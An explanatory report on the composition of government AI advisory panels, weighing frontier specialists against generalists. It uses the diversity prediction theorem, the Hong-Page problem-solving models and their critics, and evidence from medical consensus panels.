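# Generalists and specialists on government expert groups for AI and other advanced technology

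## What are public expert groups, and what is the disagreement about who should sit on them?

A public expert group is a body of outside experts whom a government or an international organisation appoints to advise it. Its members can recommend, warn and criticise, but they cannot make law. Such groups are long established and very common. President Truman set up a scientific committee to advise on defence research in 1951, and every US president since has kept some version of it, according to *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024), a study of the White House's science council. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, was using more than 800 expert groups when the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, examined them in an inquiry that ended in 2017. American federal agencies have relied on roughly 1,000 committees, on subjects from Covid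 vaccines to boating safety, which cost $400 million a year according to Scientific American. The second Trump administration has terminated more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a count by the journal *Nature* reported in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026).

Since the late 2010s governments have set up such groups for artificial intelligence, and choosing their members is difficult. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, and replace them every few months, so few people outside those companies know from their own work what the models can do. But the models affect hospitals, courts and labour markets, and the people who build and test them have no special knowledge of those areas. Governments therefore have to split a limited number of seats between people who know the models and people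 who know the areas they affect. Nobody has tested directly which split works better for an AI advisory body. The evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of panel, forecasting contests and the groups' own records, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

### What sets an expert group apart

The European Commission's *horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) define an expert group as a consultative body that the Commission or one of its departments sets up to get advice and expertise, and that it expects to meet more than once. Its consultative role distinguishes it from a regulator. For example, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in 2024. These models can do many different tasks, and include those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.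 The Scientific Panel, a group of sixty outside experts, advises the office and can tell it that a model looks dangerous, but the office decides what to do.

Government testing offices also differ because their staff are public employees. The United States has one in its Commerce Department, which assesses the safety of new AI models on a budget of $10 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a recent request for its officials to report informally to a White House office, and critics' fears that the White House might alter or mute their findings. An outside adviser can, at least in principle, give unwelcome advice and return to a job elsewhere.

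Parliamentary staff work for elected politicians and help them negotiate the text of laws, so nobody expects them to be neutral between parties. For example, Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, and took part in the technical-level negotiations on the AI Act. His complaint about expert groups is discussed below.

Expert groups are harder to distinguish from stakeholder forums, since both consist of outsiders who give advice. They differ in the capacity in which their members sit. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed two bodies for the AI Act, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and deal with general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum has 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission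 sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), and advises on a much wider range of questions, including technical standards. The EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity have permanent seats on it.

The Commission's general rules show how small the difference between an independent expert and a representative can be. Some individuals are appointed to act independently and in the public interest, and others to represent an interest that several stakeholders share. Organisations, national authorities and other public bodies can also be members, so the Commission uses "expert group" more loosely than this report does. Applicants for the independent seats must declare their interests. If officials find a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a member's judgement, they can reject the applicant or exclude them from certain discussions and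 votes. They can also appoint the same person, with the same knowledge, as a representative of that interest.

### The jobs such groups do

Many expert groups summarise evidence. *Government and academia*, a review by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes how the British government convenes its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies when a crisis breaks and picks members to fit the crisis. For Covid, the chief scientific adviser drew on virology, epidemiological modelling, paediatrics and behavioural science. The review also describes two kinds of standing group in Whitehall. Science advisory councils take a strategic view across all of a department's work, while science advisory committees have a narrower role, such as checking data or testing a proposed policy on one topic.

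Other groups exist partly to warn. The EU's Scientific Panel can issue what the Act calls qualified alerts about systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October 2026, when it had been in place for four months, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the meeting and the skills the Commission recruited for, including capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power.

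Drafting is a third job, and it takes more of the members' time. Commission groups help officials prepare legislative proposals. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led the writing of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Groups also propose strategy. In the late 2010s, the US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to do this for defence and intelligence.

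Governments also use expert groups in ways they publicise less. A group can lend its prestige to a decision that officials have already made, take the blame for an unpopular one, or give ministers a reason to put off deciding. Evans and Matthews list all of these among the established political uses of advisory committees, and their American evidence, set out below, matters a good deal for judging whether a group has worked.

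### Three kinds of expert

The argument about membership turns on three sorts of background, which people tend to run together.

A frontier specialist has hands-on experience of building, testing or evaluating frontier AI models. One example is Mantas Mazeika, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel and a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit. CAIS's announcement, *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026), mentions research on catastrophic AI risks and on making models resistant to tampering.

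An AI generalist knows the field broadly but hasn't worked on frontier models. Examples include a computer science professor who has spent twenty years on image recognition for medical scans and a philosopher who writes about fairness in automated hiring. Both can explain what machine learning is and where it tends to go wrong, but they have no first-hand way of knowing whether this autumn's models can break into a bank's network on their own.

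A policy generalist has a skill in law, economics, administration or public policy that applies to many subjects. An example is an economist who has worked for a finance ministry on energy prices, then hospital funding, then telecoms competition. Generalists may know little about AI when appointed, but governments choose them because they know how markets respond to a rule, or which agency would have to carry it out.

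These labels describe experience, and a person can fit more than one. Some advisory bodies want both range and depth in the same person. The British culture department, for example, has a "college of experts", a pool of 58 outside specialists whom officials call on for about five unpaid days a year, and expects its members to act as both "generous generalists" and "focused experts". The distinction is still useful because two of the clearest complaints about AI advisory groups seem to contradict each other unless the reader knows which kind of expert each critic means.

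### Too many generalists, or too many technologists?

Zenner (2025) published *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* at the end of October 2025, a month after the Commission closed its call for applicants to the Scientific Panel. He wrote that over the past few years Europe had had countless expert groups made up only of "AI generalists", with "rather mixed" results. In his view, the members were often too close to public debate and too far from advanced technology. He wanted the opposite for the new panel, writing that "the more specialized a profile on advanced AI, the better."

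This panel must judge which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them, and must notice risks that have not yet appeared. He argued that the Commission therefore needs people with a record of following frontier developments and scrutinising companies' claims about their own products. He singled out third-party evaluators, who have found out what models can do while working outside the companies that make them. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties who shape frontier AI now, and did not want "a panel of retirees". As evidence, he cited the Code of Practice, crediting a large part of its adoption to the vice-chairs, who "brought hands-on expertise and put in countless hours".

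That sentence provides most of the factual evidence in his article, and it combines two explanations. The code may have turned out well because of hands-on expertise or because of the hours spent on it, and a diligent generalist could have put in those hours. Zenner also did not name the earlier groups or say what was mixed about their results. His claim is an impression, though a useful one because he was close to the events.

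He conceded that the best people in the field often have ties to industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). He thought this acceptable as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. That standard is looser than the Commission's rules for independent seats, under which officials screen each applicant. The academics and think-tank researchers he had in mind work "at the intersection of science and policy", so he was not asking for engineers with no experience of government. Most of his remaining criticism was of the national quotas that member states had secured for the panel.

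Two years earlier, Matthew Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market policy institute in Virginia, had made the opposite complaint. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he argued that American officials kept handing AI policy to technologists. By his count, every commissioner on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. On the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, 22 of 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Lynne Parker, a distinguished robotics researcher, had directed the National AI Initiative Office until shortly before he wrote.

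He thought this was a mistake because AI is a general-purpose technology that affects healthcare, transport, copyright, education and work. People who understand how a model is built, or what chips it runs on, "cannot speak with authority" on all of that. He also argued that a group whose members all have the same training will share the same blind spots. His main example was a task force on a national computing resource for AI research. Congress had appointed technical experts to it by law, and in his view it treated an economic problem as an engineering one. He saw the same deference outside formal bodies, in how quickly politicians took up the proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to license powerful AI models.

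Mittelsteadt counted who sat on the bodies, but his counts do not show that the bodies did badly, and apart from the task force he said little about results. He allowed that the influence of celebrity technologists cannot be measured, that the federal bodies he counted had little direct authority, and that his own word "crisis" was a bit melodramatic. His largest concession was that government is short of technical people and that, in most cases, its AI bodies do not have enough technical capacity. He cited a survey in which 87% of federal leaders reported significant gaps in AI resources, and recalled the failed launch of the government's health insurance website in 2013. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, wanted Congress to stop requiring technical members by law and officials to add a critical mass of non-technical ones. He also proposed training for the civil servants who receive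 the advice.

Mittelsteadt separates technical people from everyone else, while Zenner separates technical people who work on frontier models from those who do not. Mittelsteadt sees Parker, a robotics expert at the head of a federal AI office, as a clear case of technologist rule. By Zenner's standard she might well be an AI generalist, since expertise in robotics need not involve testing large language models, and there were none to test when she built up that expertise. A committee of 22 computer scientists and executives could therefore disappoint both critics if it included no economist and no one who had evaluated a frontier model.

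The "technologist" category is also very wide. It includes company executives, some of whom have not written code for decades, and officials at technical agencies, even those whose own work is administrative. The current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House from outside government, illustrates this range. Scientific American's *There's a glaring hole in the president's new science and tech council* pointed out that, of the first 13 members President Trump named in March 2026, 12 were technology executives and one was a university researcher. The full list in FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* includes the heads of Meta and Nvidia, the chiefs of a nuclear power company and a fusion company, and a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Mittelsteadt would presumably have counted almost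 all of them as technologists, but few, if any, match the young evaluators whom Zenner wanted.

Mittelsteadt and Zenner were also writing about different kinds of bodies. Mittelsteadt wrote about commissions and offices that steer national AI policy. Zenner wrote about the Scientific Panel, which has a technical brief, while a separate forum of 174 members supplies breadth. Someone could accept both arguments and want evaluators on the Scientific Panel and economists on a national strategy commission.

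Some disagreement remains. Zenner wrote his rule for one panel, but his complaint covers European expert groups in general, and if more specialisation is always better, each seat given to a labour economist is a loss. Mittelsteadt wants a general-purpose slate of experts to guide policy, and on a body of fixed size each of them takes a seat from a technical specialist. The disagreement depends on how much close knowledge of frontier models improves a person's judgement about matters one step removed from them, such as how quickly firms will adopt AI or which rule would reduce a given harm. Neither writer tried to answer this factual question.

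### How to tell whether a group has done well

Arguments about membership often go wrong because the two sides define success differently. Four tests cover most of what people mean by success, and a group can pass one and fail another.

Accuracy is the most obvious. If a group makes a forecast or declares a class of models dangerous, events will eventually show whether it was right. Recommendations such as "build a shared computing resource" are harder to score because they are neither true nor false, but the beliefs behind them can be wrong. Mittelsteadt criticized the task force on these grounds because he thought its members had misjudged the obstacle they were trying to remove.

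Expert groups also need to be timely. In Trump's first term, the members of the President's Council took their seats more than two years after the inauguration because the White House waited for the Senate to confirm the science adviser who would chair them. In Europe, 27 months passed between the Parliament's vote on the AI Act and the appointment of the Scientific Panel, a long time in a field where a model can be obsolete in six months. Zenner's wish for members who "can actually do the work" concerns timeliness as much as accuracy.

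A group also needs acceptance from the people its advice affects, including companies that must comply, workers and the wider public. People can reject a group before it has produced anything. Within days of the March 2026 appointments, before the new council had published anything, a director at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, told reporters that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* repeated the charge.

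The last of the four is uptake, the extent to which a government acts on the advice. Advisory bodies like to report it, and it is the easiest to count but also the easiest to misread, and the history of the President's Council shows why.

Evans and Matthews studied the council from its creation in 1990 under George H.W. Bush to 2023, using its charters, reports and archived correspondence and 19 oral history interviews with former members. They adopted the political scientist Eva Krick's distinction between two roles. In its instrumental, or substantive, role a committee improves policy by working through a problem and giving officials options they did not have. In its symbolic role it supports, justifies or legitimises what the government wants to do anyway. They looked for signs of each role in the council's independence, its working conditions (size, membership, money, privacy), the kind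 of advice it gave and the publicity around it. They took private debate and detailed proposals as signs of the substantive role, and visible dependence on the White House and a carefully managed public image as signs of the symbolic one.

They found both roles strongly present under every president. The way the committee works explains how this is possible. The president picks the members, and although the law requires a committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", it lets the president decide what balance means. The president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs the meetings and approves the topics after consulting the White House. Members can ask officials for their views on recommendations before publishing them, and under George H. W. Bush the chairman circulated draft reports to Cabinet members for comment. George W. Bush's co-chairs wrote in their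 parting memorandum that close ties to the administration had led to reports on subjects it already cared about, which had made the reports useful to it.

A council that works like this will have a good share of its advice adopted, whether or not the advice changed anyone's mind. For example, officials under President Clinton had already drafted the plan for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme, when the science adviser asked the council to review it. The council backed the plan and suggested spending some of the money on social and ethical questions, and the programme went ahead. Judged by how much advice was adopted, this is a success. But the council may have contributed only the clause on ethics and a respectable endorsement, which was perhaps what the White House wanted.

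Other cases look much more like influence. Under President Obama the council recommended changes to the rules on hearing aids, and the US drug regulator later allowed people to buy them without a prescription. Its report on forensic science has given American courts a new basis for deciding which evidence to admit, largely outside the control of the president who commissioned it. Evans and Matthews also trace a 2015 White House directorate for global health security to the council's report on the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. The council's influence there is less clear, because the 2014 Ebola epidemic came in between and would have pushed any government in the same direction.

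Low uptake can also be misleading. A president may ignore good advice because it is expensive or an election is near, and Evans and Matthews count well-developed options as a sign of the substantive role even when nobody acts on them. The attention and money a council receives also vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of its members. Obama's council produced 36 reports and letters with 440 recommendations in eight years, which the study connects with above-average budgets, regular meetings and a president who often attended them. Trump never met with his first council, which produced three reports. Size also mattered. George W. Bush's council had 35 members, which his co-chairs thought too many to manage, and about a quarter of them became inactive. In Britain, the Institute for Government thinks officials make less use of advisory bodies because these bodies are reorganised too often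 to settle in.

The study provides limited evidence on composition. Former members tend to overstate their own importance, and Evans and Matthews did not measure how many recommendations the government carried out. They call for someone to develop a measure of expert influence. They favour members with varied perspectives because they think this improves advice, but they base that view on earlier theoretical work, not on a comparison of different presidents' councils.

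A current case will show how little the adoption of a group's advice reveals about its quality. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reported that in October 2026 Trump's AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, decided to commission a report from the council on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Trump had already rejected calls for more regulation and had brokered a voluntary agreement with the companies instead. If the council, which includes technology executives, recommends voluntary measures, the White House will very probably adopt nearly all of them, but that will not be evidence either way about whether the council judged the risks correctly.

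## Why might a mixed group beat a group of the best specialists?

Mittelsteadt warned that people with the same training share the same blind spots. For example, when a group estimates a number by averaging its members' guesses, good forecasters can still do badly if they all guess too high. Adding a worse forecaster who guesses too low can then bring the average closer to the right number.

### Averaging guesses

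Suppose a health ministry asks three frontier AI specialists how many weeks its hospitals will need to bring a new AI tool into everyday use. They guess 80, 82 and 84, but the answer turns out to be 100. All three know how good the tool is but underestimate how long hospitals take to buy software and train staff. Their average guess is 82, which is 18 weeks too low. Statisticians usually square an error like this, which makes large errors count for much more than small ones and treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The group's squared error is 18 × 18, or 324.

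That figure depends on how good the members are individually and how much they disagree. The *average squared error* measures how good they are: take each member's distance from the truth, square it, and average the results. The specialists missed by 20, 18 and 16, so the squares are 400, 324 and 256, and their average is about 326.7. The *spread* measures disagreement: take the distance of each guess from the group's own average, square it, and average again. Those distances are 2, 0 and 2, which gives a spread of about 2.7. For any group and any set of guesses,

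group's squared error = average squared error − spread

and here 326.7 − 2.7 is indeed 324.

The proof needs only school algebra. Call a member's guess g, the group's average guess m and the truth t. Then

g − t = (g − m) + (m − t)

and squaring both sides gives

(g − t)² = (g − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(g − m)(m − t)

When we average this over all the members, the last term is zero, because m − t is the same for everybody and the guesses above the average exactly cancel the guesses below it. That leaves the average squared error on the left, and the spread plus the group's squared error on the right.

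Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) illustrates it with seven published forecasts of the 2005 NFL draft, in which American football teams take turns to pick new players. Page added up each forecaster's squared errors over the first dozen picks. The best forecaster scored 75, the worst 235, and the average was 137.3. The average of all seven forecasts scored only 34.4, which is the average score minus the spread of 102.9. This group beat its best member, which won't always happen, but a group never does worse than its members do on average, because the spread can't be negative.

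Suppose the ministry replaces the specialist who guessed 82. One candidate is an official who has spent years buying hospital software and guesses 130. Another is an enthusiast who has read that hospitals are rushing to adopt AI and guesses 40.

| Group | Guesses | Average guess | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 80, 82, 84 | 82 | 326.7 | 2.7 | 324 |
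| Two specialists and the official | 80, 84, 130 | 98 | 518.7 | 514.7 | 4 |
| Two specialists and the enthusiast | 80, 84, 40 | 68 | 1,418.7 | 394.7 | 1,024 |

The official is a worse forecaster than any of the specialists, and the members' average squared error rises by more than half when he joins. Yet the group's forecast is only two weeks off. The enthusiast also makes the group far more diverse than the three specialists were, but the group's squared error triples. Breadth helps only when the new member's errors differ from those of the people already there. In this example, any guess between 82 and 190 would have improved on the three specialists' forecast. The best guess would have been 136, even though it misses by twice as much as the guess of the specialist who left.

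The ministry can't calculate this in advance because it doesn't know the right answer, but it can ask whether a candidate's guess would draw on different evidence. The official has purchasing records that the specialists have never seen, while the enthusiast has an exaggerated version of what they already believe. Forecasts of AI progress provide some evidence on whether AI specialists really do err in the same direction.

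Page concluded from the identity that "diversity matters just as much as individual ability". Álvaro Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objected that nobody can change one term and hold the other fixed, since both are calculated from the same guesses. He gives a two-person example in which the spread more than triples and the group's squared error grows more than fortyfold. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives the safe version of the claim, which is that when two groups have the same average error, the one with more spread is more accurate. Page has accepted the point too, writing in a later book, which Romaniega quotes, that picking the three most diverse people makes even less sense than picking the three most accurate.

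A ministry could also ask one good person instead of a group. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed that if the ministry picks that person for skill rather than at random, a simple average of the group's estimates is not always the wiser choice. They also proved that there is always some way of combining the members' estimates, fixed in advance, that makes the group the wiser choice.

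### Solving problems together

Expert groups usually look for a solution, such as a workable test for dangerous models, and improve on each other's proposals, rather than averaging numbers. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled this process in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They asked whether an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants should hire 20 of the highest scorers or 20 applicants picked at random.

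In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 possible solutions sit in a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver has a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 different solvers. A solver with the list 1, 4, 11 checks the solution one place ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then checks four places ahead of its current position, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Hong and Page scored each solver by the average value it reached from all 2,000 starting points, then compared a team of the ten top scorers with a team of ten chosen at random. Each team member started where the previous one had stopped, and the team finished when no member could find an improvement.

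Over 50 trials the random teams averaged 94.53 and the teams of top scorers averaged 92.56. The top scorers did worse because they were too alike. On any circle the best lists tend to contain the same few numbers, so the best solvers get stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page let the numbers run up to 20, which allows 6,840 different solvers, the random teams' lead grew, with averages of 96.08 and 93.52. When they kept the original lists and doubled the teams to twenty members, the lead shrank to under a point, because a bigger team of top scorers is more varied.

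The solvers in this simulation barely differ in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. On questions about what frontier models can do, the gap between someone who has spent years testing them and someone who never has is presumably much wider.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem under stronger assumptions. They assumed that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that no solver always finds the best one. They also assumed that, from any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can move to a different one, and that one solver does better on average than any other. Under these conditions, and for suitably large numbers of solvers, a random team will beat a team of the best with probability one. Page was clear that everyone in the pool must have some relevant ability, and that nobody should expect anthropologists and economists in a physics lab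 to produce cold fusion.

A coach choosing a relay team takes the fastest runners. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes Hong and Page to have shown that it is not true by definition that the best individuals make the best problem-solving group. Other readers drew stronger conclusions. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson said the result showed that diverse non-experts solve many problems better than experts do, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore made it central to her case for democracy over rule by experts. *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues, criticised this political use of the model.

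### The dispute over the result

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, attacked almost every part of the theorem. She first showed that it was false as stated. If two solutions have exactly the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them forever without making progress. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but she considered the repaired version trivial.

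Thompson explained why with a pool of six solvers and a die. If you throw the die fifty times to choose a group, it will almost certainly include at least one copy of all six. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, you will almost certainly get fifty copies of the best one. In the model, extra copies add nothing, because each gets stuck exactly where the others do. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers, including the best, with the best one working alone, so it is no surprise that the six do better. Thompson also pointed out that real people are not copies of each other. Ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, she wrote, but ten humans are unlikely to do that.

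This objection does not apply to the simulation, where the ten top scorers are all different. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. To check this, she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

The weak point in Hong and Page's argument was their measure of diversity, which treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. They also reran the original comparison on 1,000 random circles with teams of nine, and the random team beat the team of best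 individual performers 97.6% of the time. Variety of method does seem to explain why the random teams did so well in the simulation.

The theorem has fared worse. Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn replied to Thompson that a rule for breaking ties removes her counterexample. Romaniega answered that such a rule only chooses between tied solutions and never leads to a better one. The theorem works if somebody in the pool can always make a real improvement, and he sees that as an assumption about ability, so the conclusion is nearly contained in the premises. He then offered his own theorem, in which the able team beats the diverse one. It assumes that the able team can always make progress and that the diverse team includes a member who makes one solution worse and can trap the group in a disagreement, so its conclusion is also nearly contained in its premises.

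### When the best do win

Grim and colleagues also thought "luckiest" would be a fairer word than "best" for the top solvers in this model. The values on each circle are random, so a solver that comes top on one has no advantage on the next. A real expert does well on new problems of the same kind, so they smoothed the circles by giving neighbouring solutions similar values. Success on one circle then began to predict success on others. Beyond a modest degree of smoothing, teams of top scorers beat the random teams. The margin was tiny (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting) but persisted as the circles became smoother.

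Random teams again did better than teams of top scorers when the range of step lengths was wider. They also did better when the teams were larger, and when all the members proposed solutions at once instead of taking turns. In many respects, teams that mixed top scorers with random solvers did better than teams made up of only one kind.

Checking whether a new AI model can break into computer networks is probably a "smooth" problem, since people who tested the last model know which methods mislead. Working out how a rule will affect hospitals, courts and small firms at once may call for more methods than any one profession has. But nobody has measured how smooth either problem is, so a government can't use the problem-solving model to decide how to divide the seats on an AI panel. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and was more critical,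 concluding that they give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability.

### What changes in a committee

Hong and Page acknowledged that their model ignores communication and learning, but committee members talk to each other. In the hospital example, suppose the official listens to the two specialists before answering and lowers his guess from 130 to 90. His own error falls from 30 weeks to 10, but the group's average drops from 98 to 84.7, and its squared error rises from 4 to about 235. Wu (2024), in *Better than best*, found a related effect in simulations of problem solving. Groups whose members always adopted the best solution they knew of could do worse than groups whose members adopted, at random, any solution better than their own. A chair can collect written estimates before the discussion starts, which would have preserved the official's estimate of 130. That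 is harder in a group that spends months drafting a common text.

Status distorts the result even if everyone sticks to their first opinion. In Hong and Page's relay, the team takes up an improvement no matter who finds it. In a committee, a famous computer scientist's view may outweigh a purchasing official's, even on purchasing. If the chair in effect gives each specialist 45% of the weight and the official 10%, the group's estimate is 86.8 and its squared error about 174. Unequal weights can make sense when they follow skill, but a chair who goes by reputation may not be weighting by skill. Hong and Page also cited research in which groups whose members differed in identity, training and expertise often had more conflict and less mutual respect and trust. That would make members slower to take up each other's ideas.

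The assumption most likely to fail on an AI panel is that everyone recognises a better answer when they see it. Hong and Page's solvers all read the same values off the same circle, so when one finds an improvement, the others accept it at once. But suppose a company reports that its new model failed a test of whether it can write a working cyberattack. An evaluator on the panel suspects that the company gave the model too little time and the wrong tools. The other members can't check this, so they must either trust her or outvote her. If they outvote her and she was right, the panel has done worse than she would have done alone. Each extra member who can't follow her argument makes this more likely.

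Some questions have no right answer for a group to recognise. Models of collective problem solving usually assume that scientists with the same evidence will agree on the value of each approach. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity?* challenges this assumption even for science, and it is less plausible for a policy panel. An engineer and a lawyer can agree about what an AI model can do but disagree about how much risk the public should bear for its benefits. The error identity does not apply to that disagreement, because there is no true value for the average to be close to. A government may still want both on the panel, but to gain acceptance for the panel's advice rather than to make it more accurate.

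Measured results vary, as expected with this many conditions. According to *The Diversity Gap*, a review article in a psychology journal, quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves a group's knowledge, often find no effect, and sometimes find harm. Medical panels resemble a government committee more closely than any simulation does, because their members are real people who argue before they decide.

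## Does changing who sits on a panel change what it recommends?

In medicine, changing a panel's members does change what it recommends, often in a direction predictable from their jobs. Health services rely on expert panels to decide when a treatment is worth giving, and many of these panels record their judgements as numbers. Researchers can therefore put the same questions to panels with different members and compare the answers. Nobody has done this with an AI advisory group.

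### How a medical panel reaches a verdict

RAND, an American research organisation, developed a widely used method for having expert panels rate medical procedures. As Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016) describe it in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, staff first review the published research on a procedure. They then list the kinds of patient a doctor might offer it to, sorted by symptoms, medical history and test results. They call each entry an indication, and one procedure can have hundreds. Nine panel members, some academics and some practising clinicians, receive the list and the review. Each member, working alone, rates the procedure for every indication from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). A procedure is appropriate if its expected benefit to the patient exceeds its expected harm by enough to make it worth doing.

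Then the panel meets. Members see their own ratings next to everyone else's, discuss the differences and rate each indication again. They don't have to agree. The panel's verdict is the median, the middle of the nine ratings when they are put in order. A median of 7 to 9 means appropriate, 4 to 6 means uncertain, and 1 to 3 means inappropriate. Staff also check for disagreement, which on one definition means that at least one member chose 3 or lower and at least one chose 7 or higher. If the ratings are 2, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the median is 7, but because one member chose 2, staff record a disagreement and do not class the procedure as appropriate.

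The private first round records an unusual estimate, like the purchasing official's, before the discussion. A famous member can still persuade the others, but that member's rating counts no more than anyone else's.

Coulter and colleagues reported that when three panels separately rated hysterectomies and operations to restore blood flow to the heart, their ratings varied much less than the decisions of doctors working alone. Raine, Sanderson and Black were less confident about small discussion groups in general. In *Developing clinical guidelines*, they thought that about ten people talking face to face could easily reach an unrepresentative judgement, and that large postal surveys were more reliable but worse at bringing out people's reasons.

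### Specialists and their own procedures

In 1990 and 1991 RAND ran two panels on spinal manipulation, a hands-on treatment for low back pain. One had only chiropractors, who practise it, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared the results. Both panels called the treatment inappropriate more often than appropriate, but the panel of chiropractors was more likely to approve it.

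*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Surgery* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) made a similar comparison within a single panel. Nine doctors rated an operation to repair a swelling in the body's main artery, and three of them were vascular surgeons, who perform it. Across 782 indications, the surgeons' ratings of appropriateness averaged 5.1 and the other six doctors' averaged 4.5. On the stricter question of whether the operation was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

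Even with these gaps, replacing three of the panel's other doctors with surgeons who shared the views of the three already on it would have raised the average appropriateness rating only from 4.7 to 4.9. A shift of that size changes the verdict only on indications close to a cut-off. The difference grows when one profession fills every seat, such as when a specialist society writes its own guidelines. The three surgeons agreed with their societies' guidelines much more than the other doctors did, and Herrin and colleagues thought this explained why the panel and the societies reached such different conclusions. They also warned that a panel's summary rating can hide a sharp split between professions.

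*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) found that members' specialty affected the results, but found little general evidence that their other characteristics did. The review collected 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared groups with each other. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as appropriate more often than those who don't. People whose own work would be judged by a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. Differences between countries followed no clear pattern, although EU member states bargained over nationality for the Scientific Panel.

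Specialists and ordinary practitioners agree on a great deal. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed practising doctors about the use of coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. The doctors agreed with an expert panel about whether the test was appropriate in most of the situations they were asked about. Those who worked for health maintenance organisations, which provide care for a fixed fee, rated the test as less appropriate than other doctors did, so a doctor's employer can matter as well as their specialty.

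### An experiment that could check the answers

Most of these studies show only that panels differ from each other. Rosalind Raine's research team in England also compared panels' conclusions with the results of medical research. The team chose chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome, which British doctors often treated in ways that the research did not support. It asked panels about treating these conditions with antidepressants, cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy and brief psychodynamic therapy, another talking treatment.

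The team convened 16 groups of about 11 people. Half consisted only of general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who treat most everyday illness in Britain. The other half mixed GPs with mental health professionals, about five to a group. Half the groups of each type received a review of the research. The team told half the groups to assume the health service's real budget and half to imagine an ideal one. This made eight combinations, with two groups for each. Such a factorial design lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature separately while using every group in each comparison. The members rated clinical scenarios by post, met to discuss them and then rated them again in private.

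The groups' conclusions agreed with the research evidence in 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in groups made up only of GPs, in groups that had received the review, and where the evidence matched what clinicians already believed. The assumption about budgets made no difference.

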